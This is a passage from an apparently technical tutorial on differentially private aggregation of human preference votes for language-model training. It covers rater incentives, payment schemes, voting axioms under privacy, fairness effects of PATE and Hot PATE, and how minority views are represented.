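A rater's expected benefit is the sum of each response's value to her times its probability. Lying can raise each term by a factor of at most e^ε, so the same limit applies to the sum. Her expected benefit can therefore rise by at most 10.5 percent at ε = 0.1 and 172 percent at ε = 1. If her values lie between 0 and 1, the absolute gain is also at most 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), the same limit as for an attacker's advantage. This limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1.

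Suppose 99 votes split 37 for A, 37 for B and 25 for C. The last rater values C at 1, B at 0.8 and A at 0. An honest vote for C would help her little, so she considers voting for B to keep A from winning.

| Rule | Value of voting for C | Value of voting for B | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes wins, coin toss for ties | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Exponential mechanism, ε = 1 | 0.401 | 0.498 | 0.097 |
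| Exponential mechanism, ε = 0.1 | 0.5343 | 0.5345 | 0.0002 |

At ε = 0.1 she gains almost nothing by lying, even in a tied contest.

The premises can fail. Roth warns that the percentage limit no longer holds if some results have negative value. A rater who values A at +1 and B at −1 may start from an average of zero, and any change from zero is infinite in percentage terms. The limit on her absolute gain still holds but doubles, because her values span 2 instead of 1. The first premise fails if the developer pays a bonus for agreeing with other raters, because she then gains by guessing the majority's choice, whatever the mechanism does with her vote.

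A group of g people who coordinate their votes can gain more than a single voter, raising their expected benefit by a factor of up to e^(gε). For ten people, this limit is 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and about 22,000 at ε = 1. In the 45/35/20 panel, suppose ten of C's supporters have the values above and all switch to B, which ties A and B. Their expected value rises from 0.41 to 0.45 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1 it rises from 0.005 to 0.40, so an organised group has a strong reason to vote tactically.

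### Honesty gains almost nothing either

The same argument applies to careless votes. If no single vote can change the result much, a rater has little reason to read the responses before choosing.

Suppose the last rater in the tied contest cares only about getting B. Compared with a random vote, an honest vote raises B's chance by 50 percentage points under the ordinary rule, 12 points at ε = 1 and 1.2 points at ε = 0.1. The tie makes these conditions favourable for a vote to matter.

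Roth acknowledges this objection and partly answers it. In some problems, a person's report affects what that person receives as well as the shared result. When a seller sets the price of a song privately, each buyer gets the song only if their reported value is at least the price. Someone who would pay 80 cents but reports 50 cents can hardly lower the price, and if the price is 60 cents, they miss a song they would have been glad to buy. Honesty remains close to the best strategy, and many lies leave the buyer worse off.

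A developer could copy this by giving each rater a personal assistant that follows that rater's answers. But in ordinary preference training, every user gets the same model, so the reply doesn't apply.

### Payments that make honesty the best choice

Huang and Kannan offer a fuller solution. They ask each person to report how much every option is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and run the exponential mechanism on the totals. Each person then pays

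h − (average total value to the others) − (2/ε) × S.

Both the average and S are calculated from the mechanism's lottery over the options. S is the lottery's entropy, the average of −log(probability), and it is larger when the lottery is more evenly spread. The term h depends only on the other people's reports.

A rater ends up with the average value she gets from the lottery minus this payment, which equals the average total value to everyone, plus (2/ε) × S, minus h. The exponential mechanism always chooses the lottery that maximises the first two terms, for the same reason that the policy π* maximises the penalised objective in preference training. Since she cannot change h, the mechanism maximises what she ends up with if she reports honestly.

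Huang and Kannan prove that this also works when the mechanism starts from a base measure that gives some options more weight. A language model trained ideally with a KL penalty has this form, so the payments would in principle work for it too.

Suppose each rater in the 45/35/20 panel values their preferred response at $10 and the other two at nothing, with ε = 0.5. Under the formula, A's supporters each pay about 10 cents, B's about 8 cents and C's about 0.2 cents. Raters pay more when their report takes more away from others. The developer could pay each rater a flat fee and deduct these amounts from it, since a fixed sum does not affect anyone's incentives.

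### Is this realistic for raters?

Each payment depends on everybody's reports and can reveal votes, so Huang and Kannan add Laplace noise to the payments. The noise has a scale of 1/ε times the largest possible value ($20 in this example) if each rater sees only their own payment, and n/ε times that value ($2,000) if the payments are public. Noise this large would far outweigh a charge of 10 cents. It averages out to zero, so honesty is still the best choice for someone who cares only about average income, as the proof assumes, but few raters would accept that much risk.

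The scheme also requires raters to state in dollars how much they value a model answering one way rather than another. Many would not know, and wealthier people could afford to state higher values.

Even without the noise, the penalty for lying is small. By the formulas above, a rater who lies loses (2/ε) times the KL divergence between the lottery the false report produces and the one an honest report would produce. For the exponential mechanism, that divergence is at most ε²/8, so the loss is at most ε/4 times the largest value, or 25 cents with $10 at stake and ε = 0.1. The payments make honesty better than lying, but they hardly reward the effort of forming an opinion. A flat wage and a few questions that check whether raters read the responses would do more to prevent careless voting.

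### Three axioms and one panel

A panel can vote honestly and still get an unfair result. Researchers who study voting judge rules by axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should always satisfy. Suppose 101 raters rank three responses:

- 51 rank A first, B second and C third.
- 50 rank B first, C second and A third.

This panel illustrates three axioms:

- **The Condorcet criterion.** A response that beats every other in head-to-head votes must win. A beats both B and C by 51 to 50, so A must win.
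- **The Condorcet loser criterion.** A response that loses every head-to-head vote must not win. C loses to A by 51 to 50 and to B by 101 to 0, so C must not win.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every rater prefers one response to another, the second must not win. Everyone prefers B to C, which again rules out C.

Choosing A satisfies all three axioms. But the axioms require certainty, which differential privacy with δ = 0 rules out. If enough raters changed their rankings, C would have to win. Each change can multiply C's probability of winning only by a finite factor, so that probability can never be zero. *Differentially Private Condorcet Voting* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proves that private rules cannot satisfy the Condorcet criterion or Pareto efficiency exactly.

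### How close a private rule can come

A later paper, *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), measures how nearly a private rule can satisfy each axiom. It shows that if a rule always makes a Condorcet winner at least α times as likely to win as each rival, α can be at most e^ε, or about 1.65 at ε = 0.5.

To see why, suppose one of the 51 raters who prefer A switches to preferring B. B then beats A by 51 to 50 and becomes the Condorcet winner. The rule must make A at least α times as likely as B before the switch, and B at least α times as likely as A afterwards. The ratio of A's probability to B's must therefore change by a factor of at least α². One vote can change each probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and their ratio by at most e^(2ε), so α cannot exceed e^ε.

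A simple rule reaches this limit by finding the Condorcet winner and applying randomised response to it. With three responses at ε = 0.5, it picks the Condorcet winner 45 percent of the time. It does no better when all the raters agree, because its probabilities don't depend on the size of the majority. The exponential mechanism on vote counts would pick a unanimous favourite practically every time. The limit on α is a worst-case guarantee, and a developer who aimed for it would lose accuracy in easy contests.

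Larger panels help much more with Pareto efficiency than with choosing a Condorcet winner, because reversing a unanimous preference takes many changed votes, whereas a Condorcet winner may depend on one. Li and colleagues show that no private rule that treats all responses alike can guarantee that a response everyone prefers to another is more than e^(nε/(k − 1)) times as likely to win, where n is the number of raters and k the number of responses. With 101 raters, three responses and ε = 0.5, this limit is about 92 billion. The exponential mechanism with Borda points guarantees a ratio of about 300,000.

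A long list weakens this guarantee. With 100 raters and 1,000 responses, the upper limit at ε = 0.5 is only 1.05, so the factor of 1.03 that Borda points gave earlier for a list of that length is close to the best any such rule can guarantee for every panel.

### Why the axioms compete

The two Condorcet criteria never conflict without privacy, because the same response cannot win and lose every head-to-head vote. Privacy limits how strongly a rule can satisfy both. Li and colleagues prove that if a rule makes a Condorcet winner at least α times as likely to be chosen as every other response, and every other response at least γ times as likely to be chosen as a Condorcet loser, then α × γ is at most e^ε.

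The proof uses a panel in which 51 raters rank A, B, C and 50 rank C, B, A. If one of the 51 reverses their ranking, A goes from Condorcet winner to Condorcet loser, and C does the opposite. The rule must make A αγ times as likely as C before the change and C αγ times as likely as A after it, but privacy limits how much one vote can change these probabilities. The table shows three ways to use the available factor of 1.65 at ε = 0.5.

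| Aim of the rule | A, the Condorcet winner | B | C, the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the winner | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |
| Divide the factor equally | 41.9% | 32.7% | 25.4% |
| Avoid the loser | 38.4% | 38.4% | 23.3% |

A developer who mainly wants to avoid bad responses should therefore use a different rule from a developer who wants the best response as often as possible.

Li and colleagues also prove a joint limit for the Condorcet criterion and Pareto efficiency, but it is stricter than the two separate limits only when there are fewer raters than responses. With 101 raters and three responses, the joint limit does not rule out doing well on both.

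Practical rules can still favour one over the other. In the original panel, B has 151 Borda points and A has 102, so the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.5 makes B about 457 times as likely to win, although A is the Condorcet winner. The 2022 paper found the same problem in a rule designed to find Condorcet winners. That rule randomises each head-to-head result with the exponential mechanism and repeats this until one response beats all the others. In the paper's example, which has five responses and the same 51-to-50 split, the Condorcet winner wins about 19 percent of the time and its main rival about 81 percent. The Condorcet winner has to win four contests that it leads by one vote each, while the rival has only one close contest.

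Selecting B violates the Condorcet criterion, but it may not be a bad outcome, since half the panel ranks A last and nobody ranks B last. Private rules that use the size of majorities tend to favor this kind of broad support, because a few changed votes cannot remove it.

### Fair shares when several responses win

A developer can also keep several responses as acceptable answers. *Differentially Private Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of selection, where each person approves any number of options and the rule selects a fixed number of them. One of the paper's axioms, justified representation, protects minorities. If the rule selects four responses and a quarter of the panel all approve the same response, at least one person in that quarter must approve of a selected response.

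Privacy weakens this protection too. Suppose the rule selects two of three responses, so that any 50 of 100 raters who agree deserve representation. Fifty approve only A, 49 only B and one only C. The pair B and C is unfair because it leaves out A's supporters. If one of A's supporters switches to B, the unfair pair becomes A and C. By the same reasoning as for Condorcet winners, no private rule can guarantee that every fair pair is more than e^ε times as likely as every unfair one (1.65 times at ε = 0.5). A rule that uses the counts protects larger groups better, but a minority barely large enough to qualify gets almost no protection.

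### Who bears the errors

The noise that hides individual votes changes close results more often than clear ones. If some groups' questions produce more close results, those groups suffer more errors. Tran, Dinh and colleagues (2021) examined this in *A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles*, which studies PATE, where models trained on separate records vote on labels for a student model.

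They measured how much privacy increased the student's error for each group and compared the increases. In one setting, 150 teachers voted and the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 50 votes. With two possible labels, noise of this size reverses a unanimous vote 1.7 percent of the time and a 76-to-74 vote 49 percent of the time. Cases near the boundary between two labels therefore received most of the wrong labels. People with unusual records that contained large values also tended to have larger errors.

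*On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (Tran and Fioretto, 2023) extended the tests from financial and medical records to photographs of faces. Both papers found that using more teachers narrowed the gap between groups, because the leads grew relative to the noise. But each teacher then had less data, which could make the student less accurate.

Training the student on the noisy vote shares instead of the winning label worked better. A 76-to-74 vote then marks the case as uncertain, and a little noise cannot turn it into a confident mistake. In tests on bank customers and Parkinson's patients, Tran and colleagues found that this consistently narrowed the gap between the minority and majority groups without lowering accuracy. Under their analysis, it caused no additional privacy loss, and it did not require recording who belonged to which group. They also warn that discarding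 examples on which the teachers disagree, as later versions of PATE do, could introduce its own bias.

Human panels can have the same problem when some prompts attract fewer raters. Suppose 100 people judge an English prompt and split 70 to 30, while ten people judge its Welsh version and split 7 to 3. At ε = 0.5, the exponential mechanism picks the majority's choice almost every time in English but only 73 percent of the time in Welsh. Welsh speakers get the same privacy guarantee but a much worse model. The developer could recruit more Welsh-speaking raters, or let the existing ones choose between a larger ε and less accurate labels.

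On questions of value, an error can help the minority. If noise makes the less popular response win, its supporters get what they wanted.

### Hot PATE and the spread of answers

Picking one winner is the wrong goal when several answers are legitimate. Hot PATE, the variant of PATE in which teachers share random numbers, tries to pass on the whole spread of answers. Cohen and colleagues define this goal with two conditions:

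- **Transfer.** If enough teachers each give an answer a probability of at least q, the combined system must give it a probability of at least a constant times q times the share of teachers who do so.
- **Relevance.** The combined system must not give any answer much more than its average probability among the teachers.

The first condition depends on how many teachers support an answer, which the average does not show. Suppose an answer has an average probability of 1 percent across 100 teachers. If all 100 give it 1 percent, it is common knowledge and the system can safely pass it on. If one teacher gives it 100 percent and the rest give it zero, it may come from a single person's record, and the system must suppress it to protect privacy.

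The shared random numbers separate these cases. As in the Gumbel version of report-noisy-max, each answer can be thought of as having an alarm, and a teacher chooses the answer whose alarm rings first. In Hot PATE, all the teachers start with the same random alarm times, and each adjusts them by its own probabilities. When all 100 teachers give an answer a 1 percent probability, they all choose it in about one round out of 100, and it wins that round by a wide margin. The answer known to only one teacher never gets more than one vote.

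The number of teachers needed is of order ln(1/δ)/ε, regardless of q. Ignoring constant factors, if δ is one in a million, this is about 14 teachers at ε = 1 and 138 at ε = 0.1. When too few teachers agree on any answer, the system has to return no answer.

Shared randomness helps only if the same teacher can give different answers. Suppose 70 teachers always choose A and 30 always choose B. Every round then produces the same 70-to-30 vote, and a noisy maximum would almost always return A. When teachers differ like this, Cohen and colleagues remove noisy counts below a threshold and draw an answer in proportion to the rest, so B is chosen about 30 percent of the time.

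### A stable minority of 30 percent

Raters with settled views resemble those 30 teachers. Suppose 30 percent of a panel always chooses response B and everyone else chooses A. The table shows how often B wins under the exponential mechanism.

| ε | 10 raters | 100 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.5% | 45.0% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 45.0% | 11.9% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
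| 1 | 11.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With 100 raters at ε = 0.5, the minority would probably win none of 1,000 such prompts, and a model trained on the labels would learn almost nothing of the minority's view. At ε = 0.01, the minority would win nearly half the prompts, more than its 30 percent share of raters. B wins 30 percent of the time at ε = 0.042 with 100 raters and at ε = 0.0042 with 1,000.

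These shares come from the noise, not from a decision about fairness. The noise makes any unpopular response more likely to win, whether or not a stable group supports it. If the list also contained a response C with no votes, C would win 14 percent of the time at ε = 0.042 with 100 raters. A developer who lowered ε to help a minority would mostly make the model less responsive to everyone.

The developer can deliberately give the minority its share by training on the noisy tally described earlier instead of a single label. But neither this method nor Hot PATE distinguishes a legitimate minority view from a widely shared mistake. If 30 percent of raters are wrong about a factual question, the developer may not want the model to repeat their mistake 30 percent of the time.

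For the basic-income prompt, letting raters approve more than one response may work better than proportional shares. Suppose 70 raters favour the response that argues for the policy and 30 favour the one that argues against it, but all 100 would accept the response that sets out both cases. The balanced response then receives 100 approvals and its closest rival 70. Each rater can still change any count by only 1, so at ε = 0.5 the exponential mechanism makes the balanced response about 1,800 times as likely to win as that rival.
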